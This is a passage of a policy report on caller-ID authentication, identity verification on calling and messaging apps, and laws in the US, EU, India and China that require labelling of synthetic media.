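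Stricter rules for calls entering the United States might miss much of the problem. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that most illegal calls start inside the country, because the callers set up their own American phone companies. Once someone answers, a second call over the internet connects the victim to a scammer overseas. On 19 November 2026 the FCC barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American numbers, as Mack (2026) reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. The ban closes one way to get a number, but a company that is American in name only could still get numbers for callers abroad.

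### Careless signatures

The most serious failure came in January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when voters received recorded calls in which a deepfake of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. The callers had also spoofed the number. Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of these calls with an A, and the FCC found that it had relied only on its customer's word that the customer had a right to the number. Lingo later paid a $1 million penalty.

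Lingo was not unusual. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers did so for 57%. This is strong evidence of carelessness, because no carrier could have verified a customer's right to an invalid number. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. This is weaker evidence, because a carrier that gives a B does not claim that the caller has a right to the number.

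Some scam calls carry accurate A-level signatures. Scammers can make them with a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and feeds calls into a mobile network as though they came from ordinary phones. The mobile company sees a genuine customer using a genuine number, so it signs the call at A-level. Stricter checks on the right to use a number would not catch these calls. TNS recommends analysing call patterns and checking customers instead.

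The standard leaves room for error because it lets each phone company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number. A company may also not know who is calling if it sells capacity through a chain of resellers. And the company that signs a call is paid by the caller's side. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that originating carriers earn money from the volume of traffic, not its integrity.

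Reinier Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers predicts this weakness. A gatekeeper must be able and willing to stop misconduct, but the phone company best placed to know the caller loses a customer if it asks too many questions. The receiver's company has more reason to care, but it has to rely on what the caller's company signed.

STI-GA can revoke a company's credential, but it has mostly done so over unpaid fees or missing revenue data, which is used to set the fees. In 2025 its administrator revoked the credentials of 99 companies for unpaid fees and 99 for missing data, and later reinstated 60 companies in all. The FCC says STI-GA has never permanently revoked a credential on its own initiative for a bad attestation, although some companies changed their practices after complaints. When the FCC ordered more than 2,000 entries removed from its database in December 2024, only seven companies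 faced losing their credentials as a result. STI-GA says it was cautious to avoid wrongful revocations, since some companies had a second valid entry and others quickly filed again.

The offending carriers seem few enough for a regulator to pursue. ZipDX, a telecoms company that campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 for 90%.

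The best evidence for the system is that it helps investigators trace bad calls. They used to trace a call by asking each company in turn where it had come from. A signature identifies the company that put the call on the network, so they can start there. ZipDX says the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of traces. STI-GA also lists faster tracing as one of the main benefits of STIR/SHAKEN, though it writes that the system "was never meant to be a silver bullet". Signatures let someone who received a bad call prove where it came from, much as message franking does for encrypted chats.

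### What the FCC wants to change

In its May 2026 notice, the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to collect and verify information about the owners, finances and customers of the companies that send them calls. They would also have to monitor those companies' traffic and stop serving any that are likely to be a source of illegal calls. The present rule requires only reasonable steps against a "high volume" of illegal traffic, and the proposal drops that threshold.

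The notice would also:

- write the A, B and C levels into law and specify what a company must do to verify a customer's right to a number
- make the company that deals directly with the caller choose the attestation, even if a larger company signs the call
- forbid companies to route calls over old networks on purpose when a modern route is available
- require companies to block unsigned calls that reach them over internet networks, except for emergency calls and calls from abroad that reach the first American company
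- make STI-GA vet companies before it lets them sign, and act on evidence of misuse.

The proposed base penalties are $1,000 for each call with an improper attestation and $2,500 for each call that results from a failure to check the company that sent it. At $1,000 each, Lingo's 3,978 calls would have cost nearly $4 million, about four times what it paid. Penalties at that rate would ruin a company that improperly signed millions of calls, if the FCC collected the money. The FCC proposed that the rules take effect at least 12 months after it publishes a final version, so they could not apply before mid-2027. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) describes adherence to the system so far as "inconsistent" and the results as "uneven".

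The second notice, the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (July 2026), concerns a database in which phone companies describe what they do about illegal calls. It has more than 11,000 entries. A company may accept calls directly only from companies in the database, so removal cuts a company off from the American network. The FCC wants more information from each company, stronger checks on new entries, easier removal, and measures to stop a banned company from returning under another name.

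These proposals suggest that signatures alone were not enough. The original duty required companies to install a technology, and most of the larger ones did. The new version is meant to give them a reason to make sure their signatures are accurate.

### Britain and France

Ofcom, the British regulator, considered requiring a similar system but decided in February 2024 not to proceed for the time being. Much of the British phone network still ran on older technology, so signatures would have been slow to spread. Ofcom also judged the cost too high for an uncertain benefit when there were simpler steps to take first.

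The simpler steps rely on where a call comes from. British landlines are in Britain, so if a call from abroad shows a British landline number, the number is probably spoofed. In its guidance, Ofcom tells phone companies to block such calls, with exceptions such as calls from a British firm's overseas call centre. Mobile numbers are harder to check because people take their phones abroad. But the caller's network knows whether their phone is abroad, so the recipient's phone company can in principle ask that network before it displays the number. In November 2025 the largest British mobile networks promised the government that they would upgrade their systems within a year to stop callers abroad from spoofing British numbers.

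This approach needs no tokens and doesn't require companies to vouch for their customers. It doesn't stop callers inside Britain from spoofing numbers. It would also do less good in the United States if the American Bankers Association is right about where illegal calls to Americans start.

France went further than either with the Naegelen law of 2020, which requires phone companies to authenticate the caller's number and cut off calls that fail. The companies built a national version of the same token system, and after several delays the duty to cut off calls took effect in October 2024, at first only for landline numbers. Since January 2026 companies have also had to hide French mobile numbers on calls from abroad that they cannot authenticate. Arcep, the French regulator, has reported a steep rise in complaints from people whose mobile numbers had been spoofed, which suggests that fraudsters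 moved to the numbers that the first stage did not protect.

| Country | Must companies sign calls? | What happens to a call that fails the check? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, on internet-based networks | The receiver's company decides; the FCC proposes blocking unsigned calls on internet networks | Old networks and untrue attestations |
| Britain | No | Companies block calls from abroad that show a British number they should not have | Spoofing from inside the country |
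| France | Yes | Companies must cut it off, or hide the number if it is a French mobile number from abroad | Numbers that the early stages left out |

The French rule gives a company a strong reason to sign its customers' calls, because unsigned calls will not get through. It also makes each technical mistake more harmful, because an honest caller's call is blocked. That is probably one reason France introduced it in stages.

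### Numbers and accounts

STIR/SHAKEN depends on features of the phone network that messaging and video apps lack. Every phone company uses the same numbering plan, so "this customer may use this number" means the same thing to all of them. They also rely on one list of approved certificate authorities, and a regulator can exclude a company that abuses the system. The FCC's rules define a voice service as one that connects to the public phone network and uses its numbers, so they don't cover a call between two WhatsApp users.

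An app usually has less need for signatures because one company runs both ends of the call. WhatsApp sends a code to a new user's phone number, and the user enters it to open an account. This shows that the account holder controlled the number at that moment, which is roughly what an A-level attestation confirms for a phone call. Requiring apps to copy STIR/SHAKEN would add very little.

Impersonators on apps usually falsify the name. The Signal account that impersonated Marco Rubio displayed the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which looks like an official email address but is only text the user typed. Verifying the phone number behind the account would not have better protected the diplomats. A useful duty for apps would therefore have to concern names. For example, a rule could bar apps from letting users pick a display name in the form of an email address or web domain unless they have shown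 that they control it. The check is simple, since the app need only send a code to the address, and it reveals no message content.

Messaging apps could still have to trust other companies about who sent a message. European competition law requires WhatsApp to connect with smaller messaging services that ask, and the first two, BirdyChat and Haiku, began connecting in late 2025. When a message comes from another service, WhatsApp has to rely on that service to identify the sender. Fraudsters would look for the service with the weakest checks, as robocallers look for careless phone companies. Meta can refuse a service that fails its security requirements, but it also competes with these services, so an independent regulator would be a better judge of which ones to refuse.

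Video meetings are different because many people join as guests through a link and type whatever name they like. Employers could provide the best evidence of who is taking part, since a company's sign-in system already identifies its employees and meeting software can show whether someone signed in through it. Microsoft Teams marks outside participants as external and guests who have not signed in as unverified. Such a label might have helped in the Arup fraud, but it would not stop a fraudster who had stolen an employee's password.

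### Zoom's "verified human" badge

Through its partnership with World, Zoom instead lets participants earn a badge marking them as verified humans. The badge relies on World ID, a digital credential developed by Tools for Humanity, the company that builds World's technology.

To get the full credential, a person has to visit an Orb, a metal sphere with cameras that photographs their face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a string of numbers and compares it with those of everyone already enrolled, to prevent anyone from registering twice. World says the photographs go to the person's own phone, and that it splits the string into fragments held by separate organisations so that none can reconstruct it alone.

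The phone also creates a secret number *s*, and World adds a value computed from *s* to a public list. To use the credential, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it knows the secret behind some entry on the list without revealing which one. It also sends H(*s*, *app*), where H is a hash function and *app* identifies the service. This value is always the same for one person in one app, so the service can spot duplicates, but it differs between apps, and nobody without *s* can link the values.

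A proof like this would show only that a registered person's phone is present, and a fraudster could borrow that phone. For video calls, World addresses this with Deep Face, a feature that compares the signed photograph from enrolment, a new selfie taken on the phone, and a frame of the video that the other participants see. The badge appears only if all three show the same person.

A recording of a chief financial officer, like the one the Hong Kong police described, could not earn the badge, because the executive's phone would have to supply a new selfie. A live face swap would also fail, because the face in the meeting would not match the face the fraudster had enrolled. Unlike a deepfake detector, the check does not depend on traces that the next generator may remove.

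But the badge shows only that the face on the screen belongs to a real person who has enrolled, not the person's name, employer or intentions. A fraudster who had an Orb scan could join under his own face and type the name of a lawyer whom the victim had never met, and the badge would still be accurate. An A-level attestation on a scam call from a legitimately rented number has the same fault. The badge also would not have applied to the Fideuram case, in which the fraudster posing as a law firm partner used a phone call, or to the Rubio voicemails, which had no video.

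A receiver can infer even less from a missing badge. World had enrolled fewer than 20 million people by the end of 2025, less than one in 400 of the world's population. If participants had enrolled at that rate, a meeting of ten people would have no badges about 98% of the time, so nobody would find that suspicious. Badges help against fraud only where everyone is expected to have one. An employer could arrange that for its finance department, but it could more easily require staff to sign in with company accounts, which would also show who they are.

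### The price of proof

Leaked biometric data is harder to remedy than a leaked phone number, because people can't change their irises. Regulators have repeatedly objected to World. Kenya suspended its enrolment in 2023, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in March 2024. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same that May, after finding the collection of face and iris images unnecessary and excessive. In 2025 Brazil stopped World from paying people for scans, out of concern that the money undermined their consent. World says it collects as little as it can, and its later designs store less in one place than the first ones. These orders mostly concern how World signed people up, and they do not show that its cryptography fails.

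Verification also excludes people. World enrols only adults, and the nearest Orb may be hundreds of miles away. Caller-ID authentication needs no special equipment from the caller, but it has still caused trouble for deaf Americans. Many of them make calls through relay services, where an interpreter watches them sign on video and speaks to the other person. Convo, one such service, told the FCC that its phone company intended to give its users' calls a C, which could lead other companies to block them or mark them as spam. Another provider, Sorenson, wants the FCC to require an A for calls from certified relay services. The FCC has asked whether scammers could exploit such an exception. A company can vouch more easily for a customer with an ordinary contract than for someone whose call reaches the network in an unusual way.

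Anonymity may suffer most if governments make verification compulsory. The World ID proof is designed to show a service only that a person is enrolled. The FCC, by contrast, asked in a notice adopted in April 2026 whether phone companies should have to obtain and keep every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and an alternative phone number. Bode (2026), in *shaken/stir*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, reports that 16 groups have warned that the plan would undermine privacy. Bode, a long-standing critic of the FCC, argues that it would end anonymous prepaid phones and help government surveillance. Journalists' sources and women hiding from violent partners have good reason to want such phones. The FCC said in its May notice that its rules should not create new risks by requiring companies to collect sensitive data without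 safeguards.

The benefit of compulsory identification is also uncertain. South Korea requires people to prove their identity when they take out a phone contract, but voice phishing is still common there. Criminals buy or rent phones registered to other people, so the records lead the police to those people instead of the criminals.

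## Which laws require these services to detect or label synthetic media?

No law in California, India, the European Union or China clearly requires a company to run a deepfake detector on private calls. Most rules require something easier, such as reading a record that the generating tool left in a file or showing what the sender has declared. Most also concern published material, but parts of California's law and India's rules seem to cover private chats.

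### California's platform duties

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the bill AB 2713, describes the state's approach as a three-step plan in which AI companies label what their systems make as "fake", camera makers label much of what people record as "real", and large platforms show users both labels. A 2024 law, SB 942, covers the first step by requiring a hidden, machine-readable mark in AI-generated images, video and audio. Maxwell's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 942, worked with EU lawmakers, and that the first phase took effect in both places in early August 2026.

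AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers the other two steps. Platforms must comply from 1 January 2027, and makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders a year later. From January 2027, the law also forbids websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering models that don't add the hidden mark to their output. This narrows the gap that such models create but doesn't affect copies already on people's computers.

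Legislators chose platforms because that is where most people see media. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis of AB 853, notes that the earlier law left viewers to find and use an AI company's checking tool themselves. Few people would do that for a picture in a chat.

The governor signed two more changes on 30 September 2026. AB 2713 rewrote the platform duties. From January a large online platform must:

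- detect whether provenance data is "embedded into, attached to, or otherwise associated with" content on the platform
- show users clearly whether such data exists, which AI system or device made the content, and whether it has a digital signature
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download
- not "knowingly strip" the data or the signature, "to the extent technically feasible".

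SB 1000, the other change, mostly concerns AI companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the marking duty now applies to any generator that the public can use in California. It used to apply only to generators with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 took effect immediately.

### Reading a record

In this law, "detect" means finding data that somebody has attached to a file, not judging from the sound or picture whether AI made it. Platforms have to act only on data that complies with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, which in practice probably means C2PA. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1000, Becker likewise described AB 853 as a duty to "read provenance data" that meets such standards.

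WhatsApp can therefore carry a cloned voice that has no provenance record and still comply. The duty also avoids the false alarms that detectors raise. Platforms will find few records at first because very few images have a C2PA record yet, though SB 1000 should increase that share.

AB 2713 may have slightly widened what platforms must look for. AB 853 required them to look for data embedded in or attached to a file. AB 2713 added the words "otherwise associated with", which could also cover a record that is no longer in the file but is stored in an online database that the file's watermark points to. Automatic lookups would reveal who had received an image, so the law would suit private chats better if a regulator or court read it as requiring a lookup only when a user asks.

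SB 1000 also removed the requirement that AI companies offer users a visible label. Becker's reason was that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. Experiments on labels support him. The legislature kept the notices that platforms must show from January, although the same objection applies to them.

SB 1000 also takes effect later for generators that work mainly as assistive technology, such as those that produce artificial voices for people to speak with, according to the text reproduced by CalMatters (2026). From January 2029, the hidden mark must record whether a generator is in this category. An app could then avoid alarming people about a patient's synthetic voice, but every receiver could also learn that the sender probably has a disability.

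Industry groups opposed AB 853, saying that the technology was not ready. TechNet (2025), in a letter for a coalition of trade associations, argued that rigid mandates would undermine standards that groups like C2PA were still developing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) quotes the Consumer Technology Association's warning that the bill "risks freezing innovation in place". The law's limit to widely adopted standards answers much of this objection, since platforms can follow a standard as it changes. TechNet and another trade group also said that fringe services would ignore the rules, which is harder to answer. But the law is mainly useful for honest and careless senders, who mostly use the large services.

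### Which messaging services are covered

AB 853 was much broader at first. An early version covered any "messaging platform" with more than two million monthly users, along with advertising networks. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), which reproduces the successive versions, shows that the last round of amendments changed the phrase to "mass messaging platform", dropped advertising networks, and excluded broadband providers and telecommunications services. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) dates that round to 5 September 2025 and describes it as narrowing the bill.

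The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines a mass messaging platform as a direct messaging service on which users can "distribute content to more than 100 users simultaneously". A service that allows this qualifies regardless of the size of any particular chat. Its duties then cover all "content distributed on the large online platform", with no exception for a photo that one friend sends another.

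WhatsApp appears to qualify. Its groups can have 1,024 members, its channels have no limit, and about 100 million Americans use it each month. Signal allows groups of 1,000. It doesn't publish its number of users, but outside estimates are in the tens of millions. Apple's iMessage limits groups to 32 people, so it seems to fall outside the definition, even though far more Americans use it than Signal. A threshold based on group size makes sense for a law about mass distribution, but much less for fake nudes or fraud, which can cause harm when sent to one person or a group the size of a school class.

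Zoom is harder to classify. Its chat channels can hold well over 100 people, so files shared there are probably covered. A meeting with 300 participants also lets one person reach more than 100 others, but a court might not consider a meeting "direct messaging". The classification hardly matters yet for live video, because no calling service attaches C2PA data to its calls and a platform has no duty to find data that doesn't exist. The same reasoning applies to one-to-one WhatsApp calls.

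The law doesn't cover ordinary phone calls because phone companies provide a telecommunications service, which it excludes. That exclusion may not apply to texting, which the FCC classified as an "information service" in 2018. Ordinary group texts have far fewer than 100 recipients, but a company that sends bulk texts for its customers could conceivably be covered.

The largest doubt concerns the term "public-facing," which comes before "social media platform" at the start of a list that also includes file-sharing and mass messaging platforms. If the term applies to the whole list and means that the public can see the content, the law doesn't cover private chats. But the legislature defined a mass messaging platform as a direct messaging service, and most direct messages are private, so under this reading the definition would cover little besides public channels. If "public-facing" means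 only that anyone can sign up, the law covers both WhatsApp and Signal. The second reading seems slightly better, but nobody can be sure until a court or the state's attorney general takes a position.

### Encrypted chats under the California law

AB 853 and AB 2713 do not mention encryption, but other California legislation does. Under the definitions in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3273.65*, a state law on reporting abuse material excludes stand-alone messaging services with end-to-end encryption. The California Legislature's *AB 1137*, which amends that law, also excludes the encrypted parts of larger platforms. A court could infer that the legislature would have put a similar exclusion in AB 853 if it had wanted one. That inference is not very strong, because the two laws deal with different problems, and a duty to read a provenance record threatens encryption far less than a duty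 to handle reported content.

An encrypted service can obey the California law if "detect" includes detection by its app on the receiver's phone, where Google Messages already reads such records. If a court decided that the company itself must know the result, the service could not comply without breaking its encryption. The statute does not require the company to know, and such a requirement would serve no purpose, since the law aims to inform users.

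WhatsApp would still have to change how it sends photos. Meta might argue that it doesn't "strip" a record that disappears during compression, or that keeping the record isn't technically feasible. But its engineers know that compression removes the record, and a court could fairly ask why the app can't sign a new one for the compressed photo.

Signal has a more serious problem, because it deliberately removes metadata to protect its users. Under AB 2713, the duties to detect and show data do not require a platform to "maintain, display, or allow a user to download personal information". That exception doesn't cover the ban on stripping, which is in a separate subdivision and protects digital signatures. The law defines these signatures as identifying the "user or entity" that vouches for the information, so the ban, read literally, could require Signal to keep a signature that names a photographer.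 The legislature probably didn't intend this, and could fix it by extending the exception to the ban.

AB 853 sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A platform that broke a single duty every day for a year would owe about $1.8 million, unless a court counted each photo separately. That sum is trivial for Meta but large for Signal, a nonprofit. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue to collect the penalty.

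### India's declarations and checks

India's government amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, and the changes took effect on February 20. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or pictures that a computer has created or altered so that they look or sound real and people are likely to mistake them for a real person or event. The definition excludes routine editing, noise reduction and compression that leave the meaning intact, as well as good-faith use for translation or accessibility. These exclusions would exempt many harmless uses that a simple detector would flag, including most translated speech on calls.

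The first of the rules' two sets of duties applies to any intermediary whose service may enable people to create, publish, transmit or share synthetic media. The intermediary must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making or sending unlawful material, including fake nudes and deceptive imitations of a person's voice or identity. Lawful synthetic media must have a prominent label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start, along with permanent metadata where feasible. The intermediary may not let users remove the label, notice or metadata.

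The other set applies to significant social media intermediaries, which have more than five million registered users in India. Before a user displays, uploads or publishes anything, the platform must ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the item if either the user or the check identifies it as synthetic. This comes closer to a duty to run a detector than anything in California's law, because if a user lies about a file that has no provenance record, the platform can check the answer only with a classifier.

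The DF26 test of nine video detectors, the best of which had an equal error rate of 35.9%, suggests how well such checks might work. If users uploaded 1,000 videos that they declared genuine and 50 were synthetic, a platform with that error rate would correctly label 32 of the 50 and wrongly label 341 of the 950 genuine ones. A company that retrained its detector would do better, and the rules require only reasonable and proportionate measures. But platforms would still have a reason to label too much, because they risk losing their legal protection if they knowingly let unlabelled fakes through.

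India's rules do not settle whether private messages are covered. WhatsApp is a significant social media intermediary. The 2021 rules, which the new ones amend, contain special provisions for services "primarily in the nature of messaging", including the duty to trace the first sender of a message. The drafters could therefore have named messaging apps in the duty to check declarations, but they didn't. In its explanatory note to the October 2025 draft, the ministry also said that this duty would apply to published content and not to private material. But the final rule includes the word "uploading", and sending a photo on WhatsApp uploads an encrypted copy of it.

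The general duty is even broader, since it expressly mentions transmitting and sharing. But the permanent metadata must identify the system that made or altered the content, which would be an odd requirement for a service that merely carried the file. This suggests that the drafters mainly had AI tools in mind. A messaging company that offers an image generator in its app is clearly covered for that feature. Whether it must also try to block a cloned voice from elsewhere depends on how much weight a court gives the word "transmit".

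If the rules cover private chats, an encrypted app could ask senders to declare whether a file is AI-generated and include the answer in the message, or it could check the file on the sender's phone. But a fraudster would answer no, and a detector on the sender's phone is the easiest kind to evade. Blocking the file there would come close to client-side scanning, even if the app reported nothing. The word "reasonable" gives courts some room to excuse a service that cannot do this safely, but the rules have no explicit exception for encryption.

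The amendments also cut the time platforms have to remove content under a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three, and the time they have to act on certain complaints, including those about intimate images, from 24 hours to two. An encrypted service can act on a reported account within those deadlines, but it can't search other people's chats for copies of the content.

An intermediary that fails in these duties risks losing its safe harbour, and might then be liable for the underlying fraud or abuse. This could cost far more than California's fine, but the amount is much less predictable because it depends on whether a victim or prosecutor brings a case. Indian courts do review these rules, and in 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier amendment that would have let a government unit flag false information about the government's work.

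### The EU's two laws

In the EU, the AI Act covers people who make or use AI systems, and the Digital Services Act covers intermediaries. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, and it is lighter for art and satire. It does apply to professional fraudsters, though it may do little to stop them.

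Article 50 of the EU AI Act puts no duty on a company that only carries a deepfake, so WhatsApp does not have to look for, show or preserve marks identifying AI-generated media in what its users send. But many calling companies also provide AI features. When Google Meet produces a translated voice, Google is supplying a system that generates synthetic audio, and it may have to mark the result. The Act exempts tools that mainly assist with standard editing. Noise removal probably fits that exemption, and a talking avatar almost certainly does not. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

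A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. Its first draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, called for combining several kinds of marking, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single method survives every kind of editing. Messaging services have no role in this marking beyond their own AI features. But if a watermark survived WhatsApp's compression, the company could choose to detect it and show recipients a label.

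The Digital Services Act separates private messages from public ones more clearly than California does. Its rules for online platforms cover services that spread information to the public. According to an introductory passage that guides interpretation, email and private messaging fall outside that definition because the sender chooses a limited set of recipients. Public groups and open channels can fall within it if people can join without somebody deciding to admit them. A WhatsApp group of 1,000 colleagues whose administrator approves each member is therefore private under EU law, but the same group helps bring all of WhatsApp within California's definition.

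The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp as one of them for its channels, which had about 52 million users, but not for its private messages and calls. Telegram's reported user count for its public features is below the threshold, but some regulators have doubted that figure.

Under the Digital Services Act, a designated platform has to assess the serious risks its service creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible step, along with a simple way for users to mark such content. A platform may choose other measures if they work, so labels are not strictly required. WhatsApp tested an "AI content" label for channels in August, about three months after its new duties began. The test may well be a response to those duties, but the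 AI Act's disclosure rule, which took effect the same month, could also explain it. Fines for breaching the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

EU law therefore requires less labelling in private chats than California law may. The EU's ban on general monitoring also limits what member states could add. The negotiations over child sexual abuse material are the EU's main attempt to go further, but they don't specifically concern synthetic media.

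### China's checks on published content

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add visible or audible labels to content that might mislead people, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. For audio, the accompanying national standard allows either a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

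Services that spread content online have to check what users publish, and the notice they show depends on what they find:

| What the service finds | Notice it must show |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

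The service must also add its own name and an identifying number for the item to the metadata. California's law, by contrast, lets platforms leave out personal information.

The duty in the last row of the table goes beyond California's, because a service that looks for "other traces" of AI has to examine the content itself. The measures don't set an accuracy standard or specify how thoroughly a service must look. Their three levels of confidence avoid presenting a classifier's guess as fact, but people might still ignore a "suspected" notice if they see it on many genuine videos.

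The measures refer to content that users publish and to notices for the public. That wording fits a Weibo post or a public WeChat video much better than a voice message to a colleague, and it seems to exclude live calls. WeChat's private chats are not end-to-end encrypted, so Tencent, which owns the app, could check them without changing its technology. The wording of the rules, rather than encryption, therefore limits this duty in China, and the government could remove that limit by amending the measures. The measures set no fines of their own, so penalties come from other laws on cybersecurity, data and online content.

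### What American courts allow

American states that want to go further face two obstacles. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech or force people to speak. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prohibits treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Its definition of an online service is broad enough to include messaging apps.

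Two California laws on election deepfakes failed in court. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive content around elections, and AB 2839 banned people from distributing some deceptive election material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged the laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and the social media company X also challenged AB 2655. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode AB 2655 because the law would have penalised platforms for content that users had posted. He struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment.

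In an earlier ruling in the same case, in October 2024, the judge blocked most of AB 2839, partly because of its labelling rule. The law exempted satire only if it had a label in type at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls showed that the label would have filled his entire screen, and the judge found that a label that size would have overwhelmed the satire.

AB 853 could survive these rulings because it doesn't require a platform to decide whether a video is deceptive or to remove anything. The platform only passes on data that the file already contains. The federal appeals court that covers California upheld a comparable duty in *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019). The city had barred rental websites from taking bookings for unregistered homes, and the court found that a website could comply by checking each booking against a city list, without policing what hosts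 wrote in their listings. The ban on stripping data is probably the safest part, since it governs what the company's own software does to a file. The duty to display notices is somewhat more open to challenge, because it dictates how the platform presents other people's content.

Labeling requirements also raise a separate question about compelled speech. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about advertising by lawyers, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the duty isn't too burdensome. The label "This file's record names an AI image generator" fits that description well, much better than "This voice is probably fake," which is an uncertain judgment that the company might not share. A state that required labels based on a classifier would knowingly force companies to make some false statements.

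Courts have also refused to extend the *Zauderer* rule. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California has had more success defending a law that makes AI companies disclose what they trained their models on. A district court refused to suspend that law, and the state has asked the appeals court to uphold the decision against xAI's challenge, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

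Messaging services may have a weaker free-speech claim than social media. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated selecting and ranking posts in a feed as expression. It also suggested that delivering direct messages might involve too little editorial choice to count as expression. A company that says it merely carries messages will find it harder to argue that a rule about carrying them interferes with its own speech. It could still object to a law that made it add words of its own.

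Section 230 binds the states, but Congress can override it, so a federal duty would face only the constitutional obstacle. Section 230 has never blocked caller-ID authentication, because Congress imposed that duty and it doesn't depend on what callers say. The FCC has also taken small steps towards labels. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal law on robocalls, so callers generally need prior consent to use them. In August 2024 it proposed that callers also disclose the use of AI. Both measures concern callers rather than phone companies, and fraudsters will ignore them.

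State AI laws also face some political risk. A December 2025 executive order directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge them. The order cannot cancel a statute, but a lawsuit could delay one. Courts had little reason to consider AB 853's platform duties before December 2026 because those duties had not yet taken effect.

### The laws compared

| Law | Services it covers | Duty | Treatment of encryption | Penalty |
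|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: AB 853, as amended in 2026; platform duties from 1 January 2027 | Platforms with over two million monthly users, including direct messaging that allows more than 100 recipients at once; not phone calls | Find and show standard provenance data; don't knowingly strip it | Not mentioned; an app could comply on the user's phone | $5,000 per violation under AB 853, with each day separate |
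| India: 2026 amendments, from 20 February 2026 | Services that enable people to make or share synthetic media; extra duties above five million Indian users; reach into private chats unclear | Try to block unlawful fakes; label others; on large platforms, check users' declarations | No exception | Possible loss of safe harbour |
| EU: AI Act, Article 50, from 2 August 2026 | Makers and professional users of AI systems; a calling or messaging company only for its own AI features | Mark AI output; disclose deepfakes | No duty on carriers, so the question rarely arises | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
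| EU: Digital Services Act | Public platforms, with the strictest rules above 45 million EU users; WhatsApp's channels but not its chats or calls | Reduce serious risks, possibly by labelling deepfakes | Private messaging is outside the platform rules, encrypted or not | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| China: labelling measures, from 1 September 2025 | AI services, and services that spread published content | Label AI output; check published content for metadata, declarations and other traces | Not addressed | Set by other laws |

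## Do laws on fraud and intimate images reach these services?

Labelling laws depend on how a voice or picture was made, while laws on fraud and intimate images target the harm and mostly leave companies to work out how to prevent it. A law against impersonation scams applies whether the fraudster cloned a voice, hired a mimic or typed a false name. A law against sharing intimate images without consent applies whether the picture came from a camera or a "nudification" app. By December 2026 several governments had written such laws for messaging services, but the laws differ greatly in what they require and in who pays when a service fails.

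### Singapore's code for messaging apps

Singapore has the most detailed rules. Under its Online Criminal Harms Act 2023, the police can designate an online service and issue a code that the service must follow. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) took effect on 17 August 2026. It applies to text, voice and video, in groups or between two people. The seven services it covers are WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, iMessage, FaceTime, Google Messages and Google Meet, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice*. It does not cover Signal, Zoom or Microsoft Teams. The designated services have until 31 January 2027 to comply with most of the code.

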